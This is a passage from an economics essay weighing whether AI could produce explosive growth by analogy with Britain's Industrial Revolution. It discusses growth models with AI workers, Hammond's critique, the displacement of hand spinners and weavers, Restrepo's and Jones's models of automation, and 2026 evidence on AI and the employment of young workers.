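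To compare the two periods on the same scale, Clancy measured the acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth. The standard deviation measures how far growth in a typical year lies from the average, so a rise of one percentage point counts as larger when growth varies less from year to year. On this measure, a comparable acceleration today would take growth from 2% to about 2.8% a year.

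In symbols, the calculation is

new growth = 2% + (growth after − growth before) × (standard deviation now / standard deviation then)

With the growth rates used above, standard deviations of 3 points before industrialisation and 2.5 points now would give 2.8%. If pre-industrial growth was more volatile, say 5 points against 2 today, the result would be 2.4%. This method gives a lower figure than adding the percentage points whenever modern growth is steadier than pre-industrial growth.

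A critic could object that the Industrial Revolution was remarkable because growth stayed higher for generations, which yearly variation does not capture. If each year's growth were independent of the last, averaging over generations would not change the transfer. Fifty-year averages would vary about one-seventh as much as single years in both periods, so the ratio in the formula would stay the same.

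Real years are not independent, however. A harvest failure usually lowers output in one year and raises growth in the next as output recovers, so good and bad years partly cancel. Long-run averages in the old economy may therefore have been steadier than its yearly figures suggest, which would make a lasting rise more unusual. If those averages varied only half as much as independence implies, while modern averages varied as expected, the transferred increase would double from 0.8 to 1.6 points and growth today would reach 3.6%. Plagues had the opposite effect, making long-run averages vary more, because they moved incomes for a century or more. The 2.8% figure therefore depends on the choice of yearly data, but plausible corrections leave it far below 29%.

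### Whether past volatility limits a new mechanism

Harvests, epidemics and wars caused many of the swings in pre-industrial growth, and it is hard to see why the size of those swings should limit what AI could do. A standard deviation is only a unit for describing how large a change was. Coal was a different kind of change from an unusually good harvest, and nobody could have worked out from the volatility of English growth up to 1600 what steam would later make possible.

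This objection is correct, but it applies equally to the multiple. Dividing 1.03 by 0.07 does not identify a cause either, and nothing about AI guarantees the same ratio. Clancy's comparison weakens the inference from "growth once rose more than tenfold" to "growth could rise tenfold again", but it does not affect arguments that derive fast growth from how AI would work.

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three possible drivers of explosive growth: an AI workforce that can expand along with output, the speed of that expansion, and a burst of output from automating many tasks quickly. If these drivers operate as they describe, growth could rise tenfold even if Britain had never industrialised. Without them, the large multiple by which Britain's growth rose would not be a reason to expect a similar rise from AI.

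A causal account would also help to decide whether to transfer Britain's increase in growth as added percentage points or as a multiple. Added percentage points suit a mechanism that adds a new source of growth to an otherwise unchanged economy. Britain's early industrialisation was partly like this, since cotton and iron grew quickly while much of the economy changed little. A multiple suits a mechanism that scales up whatever already produces growth. If growth were proportional to research effort and AI multiplied effective research effort tenfold, growth would rise tenfold from any starting rate. The case for a multiple therefore has to rest on evidence about AI and research rather than on the British growth figures.

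### A head start for modern economies

Britain in 1600 lacked much of what a modern economy uses to develop and spread technology. Bouscasse and colleagues discuss several possible causes of early growth, including the spread of printing after 1450, rising literacy, commercial courts, marine insurance, double-entry bookkeeping and farmers' growing stake in their land. These changes took generations, and productivity growth rose only gradually, from an average of 3.2% per decade between 1600 and 1640 to 4.2% between 1640 and 1680 and 4.5% between 1680 and 1810. This estimate does not separate out capital. Bouscasse and colleagues find no sharp increase after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power over the Crown and which some economists regard as the foundation of British growth.

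An economy adopting AI already has universities, research laboratories, capital markets and an educated workforce. It does not have to spend two centuries building them, which is a good reason to expect a faster start than Britain's. Kishtainy's finding that computing raised productivity sooner than steam did also supports this.

A faster start need not lead to a higher final growth rate, because these institutions already contribute to today's 2%. Open Philanthropy describes growth in income per person in frontier economies as constant for 150 years. Over that period, electrification, computing, mass schooling and the rise of organised research sustained growth without noticeably raising its rate. Growth might have slowed without them, in which case their effect was larger than the flat trend suggests, but there is no recorded example of such advantages producing a lasting acceleration in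 a modern frontier economy.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators to see whether they point towards explosive growth. Its update of 1 July 2026 reported no decisive evidence of a transformation. This does not rule out an acceleration in its earliest stages, because output and productivity statistics would probably show a change only after firms were using AI widely.

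## Labour as an input that investment can multiply

A modern economy can use its output to buy more machines but not more workers, which limits how far investment alone can raise growth. Labour is also the most valuable input. Tamay Besiroglu puts its share at 65 to 70% of global output in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*.

Erdil and Besiroglu respond to a common objection to forecasts of explosive growth, that electricity and computers did not speed up growth in frontier economies. They agree that a new technology will probably not speed up growth, and they do not expect cheap fusion power, for example, to cause an explosion. They make an exception for AI that can do most or all human work, because it would turn labour into an input that investment can multiply.

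### Growth when investment buys workers

Suppose AI systems can do everything that people do at work, including physical tasks. Let N be the number of AI worker-equivalents, each being enough AI to do one person's job, and let c be the price of one. N then replaces L in the production function:

Y = A K^a N^(1-a)

The economy invests a share s of its output every year. It spends a fraction f of that investment on AI workers and the rest on other capital, and a fraction d of each stock wears out.

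change in N = s f Y / c − d N

change in K = s (1 − f) Y − d K

In the long run the two stocks grow at the same rate, which requires K/N to equal c (1 − f)/f. Putting that ratio into either equation gives

growth = s A (1 − f)^a (f/c)^(1-a) − d

Growth is fastest when f equals 1 − a, so the best long-run rate is

growth = s A a^a ((1 − a)/c)^(1-a) − d

Everything on the right-hand side is constant, so output keeps growing at this rate even if technology never improves. When labour was fixed, growth from capital alone eventually stopped. Here, doubling both the machines and the AI workers doubles output, so each round of investment is as productive as the last.

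For example, take a = 1/3, s = 20% and d = 10%, and set A to about 2,210 so that a worker with $540,000 of capital produces $180,000 a year.

| Price of an AI worker | Other capital per AI worker | Yearly output per AI worker | Yearly investment per AI worker | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $7,500 | $43,300 | $8,700 | 28 |
| $50,000 | $25,000 | $64,600 | $12,900 | 7 |
| $113,000 | $56,500 | $84,800 | $17,000 | 0 |
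| $500,000 | $250,000 | $139,200 | $27,800 | −6 |

In the first row, an AI worker and its equipment cost $22,500 together. Investing $8,700 a year enlarges the stock by 38%, or 28% after subtracting 10% for wear, so output doubles in less than three years. In the last row, a worker and its equipment cost $750,000 and lose $75,000 a year to wear, far more than the $27,800 invested, so AI labour does not sustain itself at that price. An economy that still had human workers would settle at a level those workers could support rather than shrink to nothing.

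Growth could be faster at first, because the economy would start with far more equipment per worker than it needed. One more worker in an economy with $540,000 of capital per worker adds $120,000 a year to output, so an AI worker bought for $15,000 would pay for itself in about six weeks.

The second column shows how much the example depends on the production function. People in this economy have $540,000 of capital each, while the cheapest AI workers have $7,500. The function assumes that firms can keep replacing equipment with labour until they reach that ratio. If an AI worker needed as much equipment as a person does, the worker and its equipment would together cost $555,000 and produce $180,000 a year. Investing a fifth of that output would add only 6.5% a year to the stock, less than it loses to wear. Cheap AI workers therefore produce explosive growth in this model only if they can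 also work with much less equipment than people use.

### What an AI worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted nearly the same model to US data for 2019, with a labour exponent of 0.7 and no allowance for wear. In their version, growth reaches 30% a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

An economy that invests 20% of its output can therefore pay up to about $15,000 for each AI worker. The paper estimates the actual cost from a published best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second, priced on the leading AI chip of 2023. The result is also about $15,000, so the paper's central case is almost exactly at the threshold.

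However, the $15,000 estimate is the cost of one year of work, while c in the model is the price of a worker that lasts until it wears out. The estimate spreads the price of a chip and its electricity over three years of use, so three years of work would cost $45,000. At that price, growth in the example above falls from 28% to 8.5%. A chip that lasts three years also loses about a third of its value each year, rather than a tenth. With that much wear and 20% of output invested, the stock of AI workers would shrink.

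Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that wear of around 30% a year would roughly double the investment needed, to 40% of output, a share that some East Asian economies have reached. They also expect AI workers to become cheaper. When they wrote, the cost of computation was halving about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of an AI worker from $45,000 to $15,000 in four years. Better software could reduce it further. But at what they treat as the high end of the range, the brain performs ten times as many operations as the best guess. An AI worker would then cost ten times as much, and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000.

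In the interview, Besiroglu was more optimistic about the price, saying that explosive growth could occur even at about $100,000 a year per AI worker if society invested enough of its income. Under the inequality in his paper, society would have to invest about 75% of output, even if the $100,000 were a one-time price rather than a yearly one.

New investment also takes time to become working capacity. Erdil and Besiroglu modelled this delay and concluded that they could safely ignore it. But in their equations, an average delay of a little over three years cuts growth from 30% to about 19%, which would still be extraordinary but is well below their definition of explosive growth. The model gives good reason to think that buying labour would speed up growth if AI workers were cheap enough. Its support for the 30% figure is weak, because modest changes in price, wear or delay change the result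 substantially.

### When output produced people

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. By that definition, labour was accumulable for most of history, though not through investment. More food allowed more people to survive and have children.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, added ideas to this process. In a Malthusian economy where productivity grows at the rate g and land has the weight b, population ends up growing at g/b. Kremer assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something, whatever the size of the population. Inventions are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once without using them up, so a population twice as large improves everyone's technology twice as fast. If q is the contribution of one person, productivity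 grows at q × L and

growth of population = (q/b) × L

More people produce more ideas, which raise output, and the higher output supports still more people. While this feedback loop lasts, each doubling of the population doubles its growth rate.

Kremer's figures for world population roughly follow this pattern. Growth rises from about 0.005% a year after 10,000 BC, when there were an estimated 4 million people, to 0.2% after 1650 and 2% in the 1960s. It then levels off and falls slightly, although the population keeps rising. The earliest numbers are the speculative ones that Garfinkel criticised, but Kremer also had a test that relies less on them. It compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. This is fairly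 good evidence that population affects ideas, though five regions are few and they differed in other ways.

A loop of this kind does not require living standards to rise steadily. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) presents a growth model built to match a history in which average living standards barely rose for thousands of years, despite better technology and many more people, and then rose dramatically in less than two centuries.

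According to Davidson, the loop broke around 1880 with the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families in richer countries. The theory predicts that growth stops accelerating without the loop, which fits the steady growth of frontier income per person since about 1900. Davidson argues that AI able to replace people in both production and research would restore the loop, with AI systems taking the place of additional people.

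Labour was therefore less fixed during the Industrial Revolution than the contrast with AI suggests. More hours of work accounted for about half of Britain's output growth between 1800 and 1830. The larger difference is how quickly labour can grow. England's population responded only weakly to income, and a newborn child could not do an adult's work for many years. World population has never grown much faster than 2% a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years. If the loop were restored, investment would set the pace of labour growth, and in the $15,000 example the AI workforce doubles in under three years.

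The loops also differ in what happens to the additional output. In a Malthusian economy, the additional people consumed most of it. AI workers need electricity and replacement parts, but what they produce beyond their upkeep and further investment is available to humans, whose population need not grow.

Davidson thinks the loop was probably important but accepts that it was not the only cause. Most research on very long-run growth instead describes a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution.

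### Ideas and fixed inputs

Restoring the loop would increase research effort as well as the number of workers, because some AI workers would do research. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that ideas are getting harder to find. The estimated exponent for the US economy is 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25% (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25).

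That is enough to make growth accelerate. If the economy doubles its AI workers, machines and research, output doubles because there is twice as much of everything, and better ideas raise it by a further 25%, for a total of 2.5 times. Output has grown by more than the inputs, so there is more to reinvest and the next doubling comes sooner. More generally, growth accelerates if

returns to accumulable inputs + 0.32 > 1

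The returns to accumulable inputs must therefore exceed 0.68, which means that inputs investment can't enlarge, such as land, must have a combined weight below 0.32.

The same condition is awkward for the theory when applied to the past. Land's estimated weight of 0.54 in pre-industrial England leaves 0.46 for labour and capital. Adding 0.32 gives 0.78, which is too low for the loop to accelerate growth. With the 1860 weight of 0.29, the sum is just above one, at 1.03. For the loop to explain earlier acceleration in England, the returns to research must have been considerably higher than they are in the modern United States. They may well have been, since early inventors had easier problems to solve. But in that case the historical record is not a test of the model with the figure that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the future.

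### Escaping land, then labour

Korinek and others draw a more direct comparison, in which AI would free production from its dependence on labour as coal and machines freed it from its dependence on land. The comparison includes the period before each change. Towns and workshop industries grew between 1600 and 1800 while land still held them back, and software and information services have grown since about 1970 while labour still constrains the economy. By contrast, the change from hunting and gathering to farming raised productivity enormously without making land any less important. On this account, a technology has to replace the scarce input as well as being highly productive.

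Labour's share of income has barely fallen in the 2020s, but this is weak evidence about whether AI will make labour an input that investment can multiply, because we would see the same thing shortly before such a change as we would if none were coming. It would help to know how much human labour goes into AI itself, including designing and making chips, building data centres, generating power and writing applications. Apparently nobody has seriously estimated this for the whole supply chain.

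A small calculation shows why that number matters. Suppose human labour keeps a weight of h in production, the number of people is constant, and investment can enlarge everything else. Let productivity grow at the rate g. If the accumulable inputs grow as fast as output, then

growth of Y = g + (1 − h) × growth of Y = g/h

This has the same form as the Malthusian formula for population, with human labour in place of land. The results below assume productivity growth of 1% a year.

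| Weight of human labour | Long-run growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 33 |

The first row resembles a rich economy today. Cutting the weight of human labour by more than half, to 0.30, raises growth by less than two percentage points, while cutting it from 0.10 to 0.03 adds 23 points. A supply chain that is 90% free of human labour would therefore support much slower growth than one that is 97% free. The calculation assumes that the weight stays the same as AI workers multiply, which would be too optimistic if AI workers were imperfect substitutes for people.

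Coal removed one limit on Britain's economy, which then grew until it reached another, and the same could happen after AI. Once labour is no longer scarce, land and energy might again limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and that people use roughly a thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth. They conclude that output could rise about a hundredfold even without more efficient use of land and energy. At 30% growth a year, that would take less than 18 years. Explosive growth could therefore occur within these limits, but it would not last long without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 10 to 33% chance that fixed inputs prevent explosive growth altogether.

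### Hammond's critique

Samuel Hammond argues in detail against these models in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He expects AI to accelerate science and raise growth, possibly dramatically, but he thinks the rise will be temporary and struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

Hammond's main objection is that the conclusion depends on the exact value of one uncertain parameter, the returns to accumulable inputs. If returns equal exactly one, growth continues forever at a constant rate. If they are slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if they are higher, output accelerates towards infinity. He therefore sees no reason to trust the forecast.

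Davidson had discussed this problem two years earlier and found that it also affects the conventional forecast. Most models that produce steady growth of 2% a year require some parameter to take an exact value. He thinks the best explanation of recent growth is that an exponentially growing number of researchers has offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. That explanation predicts slower growth as population growth slows, so the knife-edge problem is not a reason to expect 2% growth to continue.

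The word "eventually" also matters in Hammond's argument. The next table shows annual output growth, in percent, for the $15,000 example as the stock of AI workers and equipment expands while technology stays fixed.

| Returns to accumulable inputs | At the start | After the stock has grown 10-fold | After it has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.95 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 6 | 0 |

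With returns of 0.95, growth fades, but it is still 20% a year after the stock has grown a hundredfold, which takes about two decades. Over that period, it makes little difference whether returns are exactly one. With returns of 0.70, the boom is short, and unless technology also improves, Hammond is right about how it ends.

Hammond doubts that technology will improve fast enough. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, and Hammond expects the exponent of 0.32 to drift towards zero without a major breakthrough. In the Hear This Idea interview, Besiroglu replied that ideas need to contribute only a little, because copying every existing factory and office, with AI staff, should roughly double output by itself. A small gain from research is then enough to push returns above one. Besiroglu is right if copying does double output, but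 if something important stays fixed, research has to make up the difference, and a falling exponent becomes a serious problem.

Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one firm or city do not imply increasing returns across the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more productive as it expands, but people tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, which need different ideas. New firms and products spread research more thinly, so growth stays steady. Davidson had examined such a model by the economist Pietro Peretto. The model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, which fits poorly with the market concentration in many industries. It also implies that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson still thought the model made steady growth slightly more likely.

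Productivity might grow by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, as the economist Thomas Philippon finds. Hammond infers that a new technology like AI will increase the yearly amount, after which percentage growth will decline again. This pattern matters less for the argument that investment can buy more workers, in which productivity doesn't grow at all. It becomes important once land, energy or human labour limits output, because growth then depends on productivity again.

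Finally, Hammond points out that people are the ultimate customers. AI workers might produce any quantity of goods, but a person has only 24 hours a day to enjoy them, and a billionaire who owns many cars can drive only one at a time. Erdil and Besiroglu answer a similar objection by arguing that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new kinds of goods. Growth of 28% a year would quickly use up even that much room. In the $15,000 example, consumption starts at $144,000 a year for each present-day worker and would be about 150 times as high after twenty years, or more than $21 million.

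## Machines that need workers and machines that replace them

Buying AI workers speeds up growth only to the extent that they can do what people do. British machinery in the Industrial Revolution both needed workers and replaced them, sometimes through a single invention, although writers who contrast the period with AI often say that industrial machines needed workers whereas AI will replace them. The bigger difference between the two periods is where people can find other work after a machine takes over what they did.

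### Complements and substitutes

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input replaces another. Suppose machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. If firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2, and if they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5. Inputs with an elasticity above one are substitutes, and firms spend a larger share of their budget on an input as it gets cheaper. Inputs with an elasticity below one are complements, so firms spend a smaller share on the input that gets cheaper, and the scarcer input limits output.

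The production function in the earlier sections has an elasticity of exactly one. A more general formula allows other values:

Y = (0.5 K^r + 0.5 L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

In the table, σ is the elasticity. At the start, 100 machines and 100 workers produce 100 units of output, and the workers receive half of it. The number of machines then rises to 10,000 while the number of workers stays at 100. The table assumes that employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output.

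| Elasticity | Output | Wage, as a multiple of the old wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 198 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 3,025 | 5.5 | 9% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output almost doubles, and adding more machines could never raise it above 200. At an elasticity of 2, output rises thirtyfold and could keep rising without limit as machines are added, but labour's share of income falls to 9%.

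Wages rise in every row, even where machines and workers are substitutes, because the formula treats the work people do as fixed and only adds machines alongside them. A machine that takes over someone's task also moves weight in the formula from labour to capital. Suppose a new machine, barely worth installing, lowered labour's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 while the economy still had 100 machines and 100 workers. Output would stay at 100 and the wage would fall by 40%. Whether machines help or harm workers therefore depends on which tasks the machines take over as well as on the elasticity.

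### Spinners and weavers

Hand spinning was the largest manufacturing job in eighteenth-century Britain. Women and children did most of it, usually at home and for piece rates. According to the economic historian Joyce Burnette, supplying one handloom weaver with yarn could take as many as ten spinners. Humphries and Schneider provisionally estimated in the *British Academy Review* in 2018 that Britain would have needed more than 500,000 full-time spinners by 1750. Many spinners worked part-time, so the number of people who earned something from spinning may have been higher.

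Spinning machines had destroyed hundreds of thousands of hand-spinning jobs by the early nineteenth century. Factory spinners in the 1790s probably earned about twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century, but there were far fewer factory jobs. The early mills stood beside rivers in places such as the Peak District, out of reach for women who had spun in villages across the country. Some mill owners struggled to recruit and took on orphans from the workhouses. The families of former spinners lost income just as farms were cutting back on labour, and many turned to parish relief. Humphries and Schneider found that people were still bringing up the loss of spinning unprompted when officials surveyed parishes about poverty in the 1830s.

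The spinning machines that replaced hand spinners also created work for handloom weavers. Weaving needs yarn, so the two are complements, and cheap yarn ended the shortage that had limited weaving. But weaving could not have absorbed all the spinners. At ten spinners to a weaver, 11 people made a given amount of cloth by hand. If one weaver and two mill workers could make the same amount with machine-made yarn, Britain would have had to sell nearly four times as much cloth to keep employment steady. At first, demand for yarn grew too little to prevent widespread unemployment.

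The weavers' good fortune ended when power looms took over their work as well. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers around 1830 and little more than 40,000 by 1850. A weaver in 1800 could have concluded from his trade that machines complement labour, though a generation later the same trade could have suggested that they replace it.

### How new tasks restore demand for labour

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks from people, from a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines. Esposito and Zhang (2026) apply the distinction to AI in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* and note that long-run employment depends on the balance between the two effects.

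In a hypothetical economy, customers spend equal amounts on each of 100 tasks. People do 60 of them, so labour receives 60% of income. Machines then take over 12, and labour's share falls to 48%. Average pay falls too unless output rises by at least a quarter. If the economy later adds 30 new tasks and people do all of them, they do 78 of 130 tasks, and labour's share returns to 60%.

New tasks seem to have been common. David Autor and his colleagues, whose results Esposito and Zhang report, estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But a new title can describe old work, and the measurements for single decades conflict. By Autor's figures, the share of work in titles added during the previous ten years rose from 3.8% in 1990 to 11.4% in 2000. A study by the economist Jeffrey Lin, which uses a different list of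 titles, shows it falling from 8.2% to 4.4%. These data support the claim that people move into new work over generations, but they are too rough to show whether new work is now appearing faster or more slowly.

New jobs may also appear in firms that did not exist when the old jobs disappeared. Esposito and Zhang found that between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net average of nearly a million. In the industries most exposed to automation, existing firms fell behind early. New firms seem to have made up some of the difference later, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

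If AI improved and spread much faster than steam did, it could put more people out of work for a time, even if it eventually created just as many new tasks. In Esposito and Zhang's model, existing products take time to expand and new ones take time to develop, so a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts the hours that firms hire by 4.6%. When the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years.

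### Wages that lagged behind output

According to figures Robert Allen published in 2009, British output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to keep up with output only around the middle of the century. Allen's explanation is that the new technology required more capital than Britain had. Because capital was scarce, its owners earned high profits, which they reinvested, and wages rose once capital had become more plentiful.

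Allen's account gives only limited reassurance about wages under AI. More machines eventually raised wages because the machines still needed workers, and the table above shows the same effect at every elasticity it covers. But if machines could do everything a worker does, adding more of them would not change the wage.

Other historians doubt that wages lagged so badly. On Gregory Clark's figures, real wages grew faster than output per person between 1760 and 1860. Nicholas Crafts agreed with Allen that workers' purchasing power rose more slowly than output per worker, but he found that labour's share of national income changed little. Both findings can be true because workers and employers face different prices. A spinner spent her wages mostly on food and rent, while the mill owner compared them with the price of yarn, which was falling. Her wages could therefore buy little more food than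 before, even as the mill owner had to sell more yarn to pay them. Crafts argued that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, and that the period is a poor example of machines sharply reducing labour's share.

If Allen is right, most of the gains from new technology in Britain went to owners for about four decades, and AI could repeat that pattern. If Crafts is right, the Industrial Revolution gives forecasters little evidence about what happens when machines replace labour on a large scale, because that replacement did not occur across the whole economy.

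### Whether AI removes the refuge

The spinners and weavers did not face machines that could also do every other job. A steam engine could turn a shaft, but it could not keep accounts, lay bricks or nurse the sick. The railways needed drivers, guards, signalmen and clerks, and no machine could do those jobs. Many displaced workers never got such jobs, though their children often did.

AI and robots could remove this refuge if they could do new tasks as well as old ones. Firms could then give a new task to machines from the start, so there would be no period when only people could do it. In the example with 130 tasks, labour's share recovers to 60% if people do all 30 new tasks, stays at about 48% if they do half of them, and falls to 37% if machines do them all.

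In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines what would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability of computing power (compute) to do all economically valuable work. He divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but growth no longer depends on them.

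Output in the long run is then a simple sum, which one can write as

Y = p × (C + e × L)

If it takes e units of compute to reproduce one worker's work, and each unit produces p, then each worker earns p × e, which is what that compute would produce elsewhere. With L workers and C units of compute, labour's share is eL / (C + eL). This share is 50% when there is as much compute as it would take to reproduce the whole workforce's work, 10% when there is nine times as much, and 1% when there is 99 times as much. Restrepo concludes that the share eventually approaches zero.

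In this formula, pay stays at p × e even as labour's share falls, because extra compute does not reduce what a worker adds. Pay would fall if better software reduced e, the compute needed to do a person's work. If software halved e without changing p, the wage would halve too.

On Restrepo's account, people can still find work after AGI, but their work is worth less to everyone else than a handloom weaver's was in 1800. Weaving was then the bottleneck in making cloth, so cheap yarn made weavers valuable. After AGI, people would do work that the economy could manage without. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be automated because compute will have more important uses.

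These results describe where an economy would end up, but Restrepo's formula does not give a date. In their *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly describe its predictions as applying to a world with AGI and abundant computing resources. An economy could spend a long time with AI that does most tasks but not all, and the remaining tasks would matter a great deal during that time.

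### Weak links

The tasks that AI can't yet do may limit growth, as the supply of yarn once limited weaving. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls such tasks weak links. He points out that computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

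Jones and Tonetti express the idea that tasks are poor substitutes for one another as an elasticity of substitution below one. AI can still be an excellent substitute for people within a task. Even if AI did an accountant's work perfectly, a hospital could not use more accounting in place of nursing.

To see how strong the limit is, suppose an economy has many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Machines take over some tasks and do them in unlimited quantity. The people who used to do those tasks either stop working or spread evenly over the remaining tasks.

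| Tasks automated | Rise in output if displaced people stop working | Rise in output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If machines could produce unlimited output in half of all tasks, total output would only quadruple, and even that would require everyone they displaced to find new work. Over 20 years, that is about 7% growth a year. Growth of 30% a year would raise output 190-fold over the same period. In this example, machines would have to take over about 93% of tasks to achieve that, or 99.5% if displaced people stopped working. Barriers to new work, like those that kept spinners out of the mills, would therefore slow growth as well as hurt the people who faced them.

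As long as only people can do certain essential tasks, workers can earn high wages doing them, but those tasks also limit how fast the economy can grow. Once machines can do them, growth can speed up and labour's share of income falls. A forecast in which AI produces explosive growth for decades while most income still goes to labour needs some additional reason why this trade-off does not apply, such as customers who insist on human service and are willing to pay ever more for it.

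Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that automation can continue forever without making growth accelerate. Growth can stay steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In the example above, automating 5% of the remaining tasks every year makes output grow by about 11% a year if displaced people find other work, and that rate never rises. In their model, labour can also keep a large share of income even when machines do nearly everything, because machine-made goods become cheap and people spend their money on things that still need labour.

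Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate from American data that, within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At that pace, a machine that starts out as productive as a person is twice as productive after about 23 years. The main benefit of automation therefore comes from moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk about the paper, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

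Jones and Tonetti's forecasts vary widely with how fast they assume automation proceeds. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a result in which output is 4% higher by 2040, an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mostly because he thinks automation will happen sooner than they are willing to consider. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

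Weak links are a good reason to expect growth to rise later than AI's abilities do, but they give little support for any particular growth rate, since the same framework can produce both a barely visible effect and growth of 13%. The result depends on how soon machines can do the last essential tasks, which cannot be predicted from data on past automation. AI that can do almost everything would therefore make the transition faster than Britain's. But if people still had to do even a tenth of essential tasks, AI might not produce explosive growth for long.

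### Employment in 2026

If AI were already closing off the refuge, first-time job seekers would probably be among the first to notice. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divides them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In data up to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

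Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly for assistance. One would expect this pattern if AI replaced workers in some tasks and complemented them in others.

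The 19% figure is not an estimate of AI's effect, however. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education that occupations require, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. Exposed and less exposed occupations were also following somewhat different trends before ChatGPT. But other administrative records show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industry-state combinations most exposed to AI.

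Remote work is the main rival explanation. Jobs done on a computer can often be done from home, and firms may find it harder to train beginners who are not in the office. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict less hiring of beginners when analysed separately. When the two are analysed together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports similar results for pay from the economist Joshua Mask, who found that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work but found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

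The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. David Deming of Harvard told OPB that junior hiring began to fall about six months before the release of ChatGPT. In the Census Bureau paper, hiring dropped immediately after the release, before many firms could have reorganised their work around AI.

Remote work does not explain everything either. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persists when they control for it, and remote work does not obviously explain why the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. The same occupations tend to be exposed to both AI and remote work, so their effects can't be separated cleanly using data on occupations. AI probably had little to do with the early part of the decline. The widening of the gap since 2025 is better evidence that AI has had an effect, though still weak.

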